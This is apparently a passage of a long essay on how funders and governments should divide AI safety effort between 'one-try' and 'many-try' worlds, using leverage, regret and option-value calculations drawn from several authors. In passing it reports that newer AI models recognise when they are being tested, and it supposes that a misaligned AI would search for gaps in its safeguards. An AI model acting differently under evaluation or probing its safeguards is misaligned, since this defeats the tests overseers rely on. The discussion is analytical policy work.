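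Steinhardt also thought the problem might be more tractable in a world with a 10% chance of doom than in one with a 50% chance. On the curve, a unit of progress is worth 0.25 in the 50% world and 0.09 in the 10% world. If a year's work produces three times as much progress in the safer world, it does slightly more good there. A threefold difference is small for research, where one project can easily achieve ten times as much as another, so the shape of the curve alone should seldom decide a grant.

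His other reason was that much of what people gain from a project, such as skills, colleagues and organisations, would still be useful in a world other than the one they had in mind. This favours tractable problems that matter in any world, provided they are neglected enough for the people working on them to develop something new. Steinhardt didn't think this outweighed everything else, but it partly explained why his choices differed from those of people who plan for the worst case.

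He expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and was more hopeful that methods based on present evidence would still work on much stronger AI. Even so, he was excited about a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make language models fully robust against adversaries. He predicted that it would fail, but valued what its researchers would learn. The lesson for an allocator is to ask what a grant would leave behind if its assumptions about AI turned out to be wrong. A team that has learned to test models for hidden flaws would then be worth much more than documents about one abandoned system, because the team can move to another problem.

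### How much work each world will get

Steinhardt's point about neglect has an earlier and more exact form in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). Cotton-Barratt asked whether AI safety researchers should prepare for human-level AI that arrives within twenty years or in the fifty years after that. Nearly everyone then thought the later period much more likely, but Cotton-Barratt argued that early AI might still deserve more of the effort, because fewer people would have time to work on it.

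His first model calculates the value of a little extra work by multiplying the probability of facing a problem by the chance that the extra work solves it. To estimate that chance, he assumes that people have very little idea how hard the problem is, so it might take 10 researcher-years or 10,000. The chance of success then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra year is therefore worth a hundred times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 1,000, and in general its value is inversely proportional to the total.

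Cotton-Barratt then adjusts for relevance. Work done today may miss the point if AI arrives decades from now in a form nobody foresaw, so present work is usually better suited to the earlier problem. Putting the pieces together gives:

value of soon work / value of later work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later resources / soon resources)

He collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later scenario would receive 10 times the resources. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario, though it was less likely, was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3).

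The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that effort feeds on itself and grows exponentially, so someone who raises the total work on a problem by 1% today keeps it 1% higher for good. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whenever the answer is needed. The value of a grant therefore depends on how much work people have already done, since the same grant is a larger percentage of a smaller field. The median estimate was that the later problem had received 3 times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66. Under this model alone, later work was about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work.

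Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded that neither problem was orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an excellent opportunity in one would usually be better than an ordinary one in the other. He leaned weakly towards more work on early AI, as part of a portfolio of separate efforts.

The estimates were very rough. Estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30 among only five people, and Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's numbers with another's might reverse the conclusion. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every factor and 153 with the highest. The timeline estimates are also out of date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035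 or 2045, and the first two fall roughly within the period that Cotton-Barratt called soon.

His reasoning about neglect also has limits, since a problem can be neglected because there is too little time to do anything about it. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018) drew on that reasoning to recommend plans for short timelines, though it noted that the paper itself was largely undecided. A commenter asked why anyone should prepare for very short timelines if alignment is hard and most of the value comes from solving it fully. Even a researcher who found a useful method within a month would need much longer to persuade developers to use it.

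### Applying the model to one try and many

Cotton-Barratt's formula carries over to the number of tries with one addition. He treats a doubling of resources as equally useful for both problems. That is reasonable near the middle of the logistic curve, but it exaggerates the value of extra work in a world that is almost safe or almost lost. If progress grows with the logarithm of resources, the two models combine neatly, and the value of a little extra effort in each world is proportional to:

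probability × S(1 − S) × relevance / total resources

Total resources means everything people will have put into the problem by the time they need the answer. In a one-try world, all of that work has to come before the critical try, whereas in a many-try world it also includes what people do after each failure, when frightened governments and companies are likely to spend far more. The many-try problem will therefore probably receive more resources in total, even if both problems receive the same amount this year.

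Work is probably more relevant in the many-try world too, because people there can study real failures and repair what broke, whereas work for a critical try has to suit a system that nobody has built yet. This reverses the usual pattern in Cotton-Barratt's comparison, where the neglected problem was also the one people could see more clearly.

The following numbers are an illustration:

| Factor | One-try world | Many-try world | Ratio |
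|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% | 0.43 |
| S(1 − S) | 0.25 (success 50% likely) | 0.0475 (success 95% likely) | 5.3 |
| Relevance of present work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total resources (ratio inverted) | $20 million | $100 million | 5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 5.6, which is how many times more good an extra dollar does when aimed at the one-try world instead of the many-try world. If success in the one-try world is only 1% likely, with everything else unchanged, the result drops to 0.22 and the dollar is better aimed at the many-try world. Lowering the chance of a one-try world from 30% to 15% reduces the result only to 2.3. An allocator with a month for research might therefore learn more by studying what assurance work could achieve before a critical try than by refining the estimate of how likely such a try is.

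Cotton-Barratt points out that when total resources are uncertain, the right quantity to use is the average of one divided by the total, rather than one divided by the average total. Suppose that one-try work will end up with either $10 million or $1 billion, each equally likely. The average is $505 million, which suggests a crowded field. But a dollar is worth much more if the total is $10 million, so its expected value is about 25 times what the average implies. Funders who assume that others will probably take care of a problem can give far too little weight to the case in which nobody does.

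The growth model can lead to the opposite conclusion. If others have spent $90 million on assurance and $10 million on resilience, a $1 million grant enlarges the assurance field by about 1% and the resilience field by 10%. A funder who believes that both fields attract new people and money in proportion to their size has a strong reason to start with resilience. That belief is doubtful, because a large disaster could bring money into resilience regardless of the field's earlier size. But the model still gives funders a good reason to ask whether a grant would train people who go on to train others.

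### What survival would be worth

All these calculations treat survival as equally valuable in every world. Forethought, a research organisation, disputes this in its January 2026 note. It measures the leverage of work against AI takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Preventing a takeover would be worth less if a handful of people then seized power, or a war followed, than if it led to a free and peaceful world.

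The note compares its three dates on this basis. Two contributors each estimated the chances that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war, that power goes to enough people with good values, and that those people don't go astray in working out what they value or in bargaining with others. Multiplying the first contributor's estimates gives 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21 for a 2027 arrival and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27 for 2035, which makes the future after a 2035 arrival worth about 1.29 times as much. The second contributor's estimates give 0.044 and 0.068, a ratio of 1.54.

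Forethought used these ratios to estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI automates its own research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The two contributors disagreed by a factor of almost five about how good the future would be after automation in 2027 but still reached similar ratios, so people may be able to agree on where to work even when they disagree about how well things will go.

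Forethought has little confidence in its figures. It says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the shortest timeline ahead. It sees the main result as the reminder to include the value of the future at all. That seems right, and a 30–50% correction is small compared with the tenfold differences that other factors can produce.

The correction for the number of tries could go either way. In a one-try world that ends well, whoever controlled the first sufficiently powerful AI might hold enormous power afterwards, which would make survival less valuable. A many-try world might preserve more independent institutions, though repeated disasters could weaken them or lead to harsh emergency rule. If the future were worth 40% more in a many-try world than in a one-try world, the earlier ratio of 5.6 would fall to 4.0.

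Forethought also finds that where extra effort matters most depends on what the allocator has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage on short timelines, when capable people are scarcer than money. Funders have more leverage on somewhat longer timelines, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well, and funders may later be able to buy research from human-level AI that people can safely control. A foundation and a laboratory could therefore be right to focus on different timelines even if they agree on every probability.

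### How people misuse the argument

Extra effort can matter most in a scenario that is unlikely, and people who spend years working on that scenario may forget this. Cryptographers design systems as if an eavesdropper read every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Alignment researchers may assume the worst for the same reason, or because they expect their work to matter most if things go badly. Neither reason implies that the worst case is likely. Researchers do make a forecast when they argue that a misaligned AI would search for any gap in its safeguards and so would probably find even a rare weakness.

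If someone calls a scenario far-fetched, a researcher who chose it for its leverage can agree that it is unlikely and keep working, but one who thinks it is likely has to defend the forecast. Wentworth's essay rests on leverage, but in the discussion below it he also said that relying on iteration to align AGI would fail with a probability close to one. A reader could accept the essay's argument and reject that forecast. Similarly, a foundation that spends 70% of its budget on a world it considers 30% likely should still tell legislators that the probability is 30%.

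Pessimists face the opposite temptation. Once they aim at worlds that are better than they expect, they may start to assume whatever facts would make their plan work. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defends a version of this attitude. It replies to Yudkowsky, who had suggested that people who expect to fail should try to improve the log odds of survival, which he called "dying with dignity". The essay criticizes that outlook as demotivating and borrows a term from card games instead. An out is a card that could still win the game, and a player with no other hope plays as if it will come.

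Card players know which cards are left in the deck, but readers of the essay warned that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a desperate plan designed around one of them could ruin others. Each convenient assumption also lowers the chance that a plan will help. If a plan needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, all three will occur only 0.8% of the time. Even if the plan then raised the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, it would add only 0.4 points overall. A less dramatic project that added 2 points under conditions with a 30% chance of holding would add 0.6 points overall.

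Yudkowsky's log odds let people in a bleak situation count progress that would otherwise be lost in rounding, but they are a poor guide to choosing between gambles. For example, a coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But averaging the log odds of the two results makes the coin toss look equivalent to only 0.32%, so someone who maximised that average would choose the worse option.

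Funders can also make the mistake of all acting on the same calculation and moving too much money to the same world. In the example where the ratio is 4.0 in favour of one-try work, $20 million goes to the one-try world and $100 million to the many-try world. If funders moved $33 million to the one-try world, the totals would be $53 million and $67 million, and one-try work would lose its advantage, with the other factors held fixed. If they moved $60 million, many-try work would become 2.5 times as valuable as one-try work. Leverage shows where the next dollar should go, so funders have to recalculate it after others have moved money.

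One way to avoid this crowding is to spread effort in proportion to probability. If someone thinks there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it will solve itself, they would want 75% of researchers to work on the hard version. The rule is easy to follow, and it ensures that somebody works on each possibility.

The rule is also optimal for the field as a whole if success grows with the logarithm of resources and a doubling of resources is equally useful in every world. With $100 million to spend and a 30% chance of a one-try world, the field would spend $30 million on that world and $70 million on the many-try world. The next million dollars would then be worth the same in either world (0.30/30 = 0.70/70 = 0.01), so nobody could gain by moving money.

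The proportional rule assumes that doubling effort is equally useful in every world, which is rarely true. Following it literally would assign 5% of researchers to a world where alignment solves itself, and 75% to the hard world even if nothing could succeed there. If doubling effort achieved five times as much in a one-try world as in a many-try world, the field should put about 68% of its money into the one-try world, but the rule would still recommend 30%. Even where the rule suits the field as a whole, a funder adding to existing spending should put its money where the field falls furthest short of the recommended share.

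## Comparing the costs of guessing wrong

Even with good estimates of odds and leverage, an allocator may guess wrong about the number of tries, and guessing too high does a different amount of harm than guessing too low. This difference matters most for decisions that allow no compromise. A foundation can divide its budget between the two possibilities, but a government must either let a company release a model or stop it.

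| | One-try world | Many-try world |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if there is one try | People wait longer for AI's benefits but are more likely to avoid an irreversible loss | Needless caution: delayed benefits, concentrated control, lost liberty |
| Act as if there are many tries | Needless confidence: a higher chance of irreversible loss | People get the benefits sooner and correct failures as they occur |

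Needless caution can waste money and lead to preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence might be able to prevent. Caution can also concentrate control. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies are allowed to build the most capable models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. Caution can restrict liberty too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks some government action will be necessary, but he accepts that it may coerce people who doubt the risks, and that those people could turn out to be right.

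### The break-even probability

Let A be the cost of needless caution, B the cost of needless confidence, and p the probability of a one-try world. Both costs are regrets, meaning the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible had the allocator known the true world. A cautious allocator has an expected regret of (1 − p)A, and a confident one has an expected regret of pB. Caution therefore pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to:

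p > A / (A + B)

If A is 1 and B is 20, caution is the better choice when the chance of a one-try world is above 1/21, or about 5%. If A is 10 and B stays at 20, the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 33%. An allocator who puts 30% on a one-try world should be cautious in the first case but not in the second. So two people can agree on the odds and on how bad a catastrophe would be, and still want different policies because one thinks the loss from caution is ten times as large.

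Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on human survival to use the formula. At 30%, caution pays if needless confidence would be at least 2.3 times as costly as needless caution. (Someone who refuses to give any odds could simply avoid the larger of the two regrets.)

B is easy to overestimate because it includes only the loss that caution would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole loss from a catastrophe. Suppose an irreversible catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and caution would lower its chance at the critical try from 50% to 30%. B is then 20, ignoring any losses from the caution itself in that world. If caution would lower the chance only to 45%, B is 5, and the thresholds rise from 5% and 33% to 17% and 67%. If the critical try is as safe as Carlsmith's sip of water, B is close to zero, even if a failure would be irreversible.

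### Whether irreversible loss settles the matter

Some people think B is so large that the rest of the calculation hardly matters. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a modest version of this argument in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They consider only severe harms, those bad enough to significantly harm humanity, and argue that developers cannot wait until such harms are observed in the real world before deciding how to prevent them. They call this an "evidence dilemma" because developers have to prepare before they have clear evidence that AI will have the dangerous capabilities.

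That is a good reason to prepare early, even without putting an enormous number on extinction. But Shah and colleagues give priority to risks whose origins they can foresee, and leave more speculative ones to later research. They also assume that general capabilities won't jump far ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research effort, so developers can test and correct their safety methods as AI improves. Their precaution therefore relies on some of the same learning as the many-try view.

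The stronger version counts everyone who might ever live. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so B could be almost unlimited, and as B grows the break-even probability shrinks towards zero. If B is a million times A, caution is worthwhile even if the probability of a one-try world is only about one in a million. Nobody can distinguish that probability from one in a billion, so no realistic evidence could ever count against caution. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complain that cost-benefit analysis tends to produce absurd conclusions once it includes infinities.

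Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* they reject this argument as a guide for governments. They say it goes too far, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and they think democratic governments cannot base policy on that. They also think governments don't need the argument, because the standard cost-benefit analysis they already use justifies far more spending than current levels.

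Caution could also lead to irreversible losses. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban, so that humanity never gets the benefits of superintelligence, or that the power needed to enforce a pause might push the world towards totalitarian rule. He doesn't say how likely either is, and both may be much less likely than a failure at the critical try. But once A includes some chance of permanent loss, the allocator can't choose on irreversibility alone and has to compare the odds.

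Precaution also does not determine what to restrict. A worried government could require outside tests, license developers, limit chip sales, ban open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) or stop all training above a certain size. Each of these has its own A and B. For illustration, a three-month delay for outside tests might cause a loss of 1 if needless and prevent a loss of 5 if needed, so it would be worthwhile if the probability of a one-try world is above 17%. A worldwide ban might cause a loss of 50 if needless and prevent a loss of 40 if needed, so it would be worthwhile only above 56%. Someone who puts 30% on a one-try world should then support the tests and oppose the ban.

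The most damaging objection to restrictions is that they might increase the danger. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. A national security exemption might shift the work to the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting access can weaken defenders.

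Such doubts can change the answer even if the restriction is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of failure at the critical try by 20 percentage points, and a 40% chance of raising it by 20 points. On average it lowers the risk by only 4 points, so B falls from 20 to 4. If A is 1, the break-even probability rises from 5% to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, B is zero, and the restriction would not be justified even if we were certain of getting only one try.

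These doubts are more serious for some measures than for others. Bostrom thinks fewer of the problems arise when a leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. However, such leads last only months. An international ban could last much longer, but it could go wrong in more ways.

### What extraordinary restrictions would cost

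In May 2026, the journalist Thompson debated these costs with Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who had argued that AI is a normal technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson agreed that AI's effects on jobs have looked normal so far, but disagreed that its risks do. New AI systems can have abilities that even their developers did not expect, and he feared that AI would quickly become dangerous in many fields, including hacking and biology. He concluded that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

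In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan name three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

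The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification should be. A real case from that spring has at least the first two. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more people access to its Mythos model, apparently for fear that the wrong people would gain its hacking abilities. The request restricted Anthropic and its potential customers because of what other people might do.

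Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how demanding enforcement can be. Preventing their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even that worked only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and a rival state can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access to capable models, and then perhaps the next powerful digital technology.

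They also describe earlier attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The US government also limited exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the encryption rules, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the rules had lasted, the main loss would have been industries nobody had yet imagined, which is why A is so hard to estimate in advance.

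The essay is less one-sided than this history suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early computer worms gave attackers a brief but overwhelming advantage, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. They consider chip export controls a modest intervention, and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time. They prefer resilience, which places no restrictions on AI companies but requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together. They admit that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination, and that restricting a few companies is tempting partly because the president can do it alone.

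Their case is strongest for misuse by people. If a ban keeps a hacking tool from criminals for only four months, it prevents little harm unless defenders use those months well. Their case is weaker for loss of control, because resilience can replace a restriction only if people can recover, and whether they can is in dispute. They therefore say much more about A than about B. Thompson has the opposite problem. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, he doesn't say exactly what the government should forbid, so nobody can work out what his policy would cost.

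### Estimates of acceptable risk

Economists have tried to quantify both sides. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. By the standard US figures, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes more valuable to them and another purchase less so. In Jones's model, society should keep using the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in this example.

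How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), society should use the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of consumption falls somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio is 5. Today's ratio is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

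Jones also considers an AI that poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. A higher γ (gamma) means extra consumption loses value faster. The model assumes 2% growth and a 1% annual death rate without AI.

| Value of γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI makes consumption infinite, with no change in death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
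| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Even infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk in the last two rows, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing people can get from consumption. Longer lives change it much more, because the comparison is then between life gained and life lost. The earlier allocator put the risk of an irreversible failure at 15%. With γ at 2, that is three times the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but about half the acceptable risk if AI also doubles life expectancy.

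Bostrom looks at lifespan and gets much higher figures. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 more years on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

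These limits assume that people must launch now or never. When they can wait while safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom finds that the best waits are mostly short. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, so he favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

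The eight-month figure depends heavily on the assumed death rate during the wait. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, starting at once. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.8% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. At a 2.5% death rate, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to about 19%, while at 0.8% it remains worthwhile until the risk reaches about 6%, which takes roughly ten years. A more realistic death rate therefore supports a long delay, even if only the lifespans of existing people count.

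### Estimates of justified spending

A society can also spend money on safety without delaying AI or restricting anyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the danger. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP (total annual output) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

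How much spending this justifies depends on how much the spending can reduce the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, and giving them even modest weight raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

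Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. For instance, society should spend nothing if spending is five times less effective than in the main example. The ranges are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys. The 8.1% is also an average of what people should spend if they know the true values, and they may need to spend a different amount if they don't. The model gives a good reason to spend far more if useful work is available, but it isn't evidence that such work exists.

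### Which assumptions drive the answers

The estimates differ partly because they compare AI with different alternatives. The case for accepting a large risk is strongest if the only other choice is never to build advanced AI. Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model leaves out safety research and the option to wait. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pausing to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Most real proposals are to delay advanced AI or set conditions on its development, so the 97% and 35% limits are of little use in judging them.

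Bostrom also deliberately limits the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to existing people. He leaves future generations for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nevertheless called the paper's support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and his own lifespan is among those the model counts. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and life to remain something they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and suggested that his calculation might be one part of a more complex view.

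However, caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives later generations more weight, with γ at 3 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. An allocator deciding how much risk to accept should therefore closely examine claims about AI's medical benefits, since in these models lower death rates matter more than any amount of wealth.

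Finally, waiting harms some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would accept shorter delays. When a government uses a single value of A, it is deciding how to weigh a dying patient's last chance of a cure against a healthy child's chance of growing up.

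## Paying now for the ability to act later

An allocator who cannot tell which world they are in can sometimes spend a little effort now to keep both courses open, and choose between them when they know more. Economists call the gain from doing this, compared with committing today, option value.

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, about whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. People can develop a preserved area later, but they cannot restore one they have developed. If they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible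 course too often.

Suppose a dam worth 60 would flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and a survey will show which in five years. The valley's average value is 50, so a planner who compares averages would build the dam now. Waiting for the survey would let the planner keep the valley if it is worth 100, and otherwise build the dam five years late, when it is worth perhaps 50. Waiting is therefore worth 75 on average, 15 more than building now.

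Cautious AI policies can also be hard to reverse, since laws tend to outlast the reasons for them and, as Bostrom fears, a pause could become permanent. Option value is therefore a reason to choose whichever course keeps more choices open without sacrificing too much, which may not be the cautious one.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of a one-try world is 30%, and an allocator has to choose between heavy and light assurance. Heavy assurance leads to a loss of 10 in either world. Light assurance leads to no loss in a many-try world, but an expected loss of 100 in a one-try world.

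| Choice | Many-try world (70%) | One-try world (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy assurance now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Light assurance now | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| The right choice in each world | 0 | 10 | 3 |

If the allocator has to commit today, heavy assurance is better. But they can instead spend 2 on preparing, for example by training inspectors and building test facilities, and then wait for a clear signal of which world they are in. The signal arrives in time with probability q, in which case they choose correctly, at an expected cost of 3. The value of preparing depends on what they do if no signal comes.

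If the rule is to adopt heavy assurance when no signal has come by a deadline, the expected cost is 2 + 3q + 10(1 − q), or 12 − 7q, which is below 10 when q is above 2/7 (about 0.29). If the rule is to stay with light assurance until a signal comes, the expected cost is 2 + 3q + 30(1 − q), or 32 − 27q, which is below 10 only when q is above 22/27 (about 0.81). The same preparations therefore need a much more reliable signal to bring the expected cost below 10 if the default is to stay with light assurance.

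The two rules also depend on different signals. If heavy assurance is the default, a signal helps only in a many-try world, by letting the allocator save the 10, whereas if light assurance is the default, a signal helps only in a one-try world, by preventing a loss of 90. People who fear a critical try doubt that a clear warning will come before it, so the signal that the light default depends on is the one they least expect to get.

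A false signal can also make waiting worse than committing. With q at 0.6 and heavy assurance as the default, preparing has an average loss of 7.8, which is 2.2 less than the default. But that advantage disappears if more than about 14% of signals in a one-try world wrongly indicate many tries. Such errors are a realistic danger, since the newer Anthropic models that Järviniemi and colleagues studied were better at recognising a test.

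The conclusion depends little on the odds of a one-try world. Across the 15% to 65% range from Lohn's method, the minimum signal probability q that justifies preparing under the heavy default rises from 0.24 to 0.57. An allocator who expects a signal with a probability of 0.6 should therefore prepare throughout that range. Above 80%, even a certain signal would add less than the 2 that preparing subtracts, because the allocator would almost always choose heavy assurance anyway.

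### Building the capacity to regulate

The fullest proposal to buy options of this kind comes from the Institute for Law & AI, where Christoph Winter is director and Charlie Bullock a senior research fellow. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if that becomes necessary. The costs of intervening, such as delayed benefits and lost liberty, would then arise only if a government used the ability. The essay makes four assumptions:

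- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology this powerful that also has military uses.
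- Building the capacity to do so takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

A preview version by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The case for building capacity doesn't depend on this assumption, since a pessimist will want trained inspectors at least as much as an optimist does. But the case for holding back on regulation in the meantime does depend on something like it. The final essay relies on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

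Many of the proposed measures would give governments better information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models. Reporting rules make them share information with an agency in confidence, which can include trade secrets and dangerous details. Neither kind of rule has to be burdensome. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors could then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

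They also want to protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company could probably have legally released such a model without warning. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

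Other measures would keep rules from going out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. An agency could have updated the threshold quickly, but a legislature would have needed a new bill. Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

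They would spend almost without limit on all these measures. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, they argue, a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history justifies the cost many times over. This reasoning would justify nearly any measure, as would treating the loss from extinction as infinite. In the worked example, however, even a perfectly reliable signal is worth only 7. A national government may be able to pay for both preparation and assurance, but a foundation with $5 million has to consider what else it could fund.

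One of the four objections Winter and Bullock answer is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that collecting reports or hiring experts gives an agency little power to coerce anyone. Another objection is that flexible agencies are less accountable than legislatures. Winter and Bullock accept the tension, but think an unprepared government is more likely to respond to a crisis undemocratically, for instance by taking over AI development in secret.

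They concede more to the objection that governments might abuse their capacity by entrenching themselves or punishing opponents, and so they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the US Department of War, which in their view was misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need those powers in a real emergency. The omission is reasonable, but it means their programme would do more to help a government recognise a critical try than stop one.

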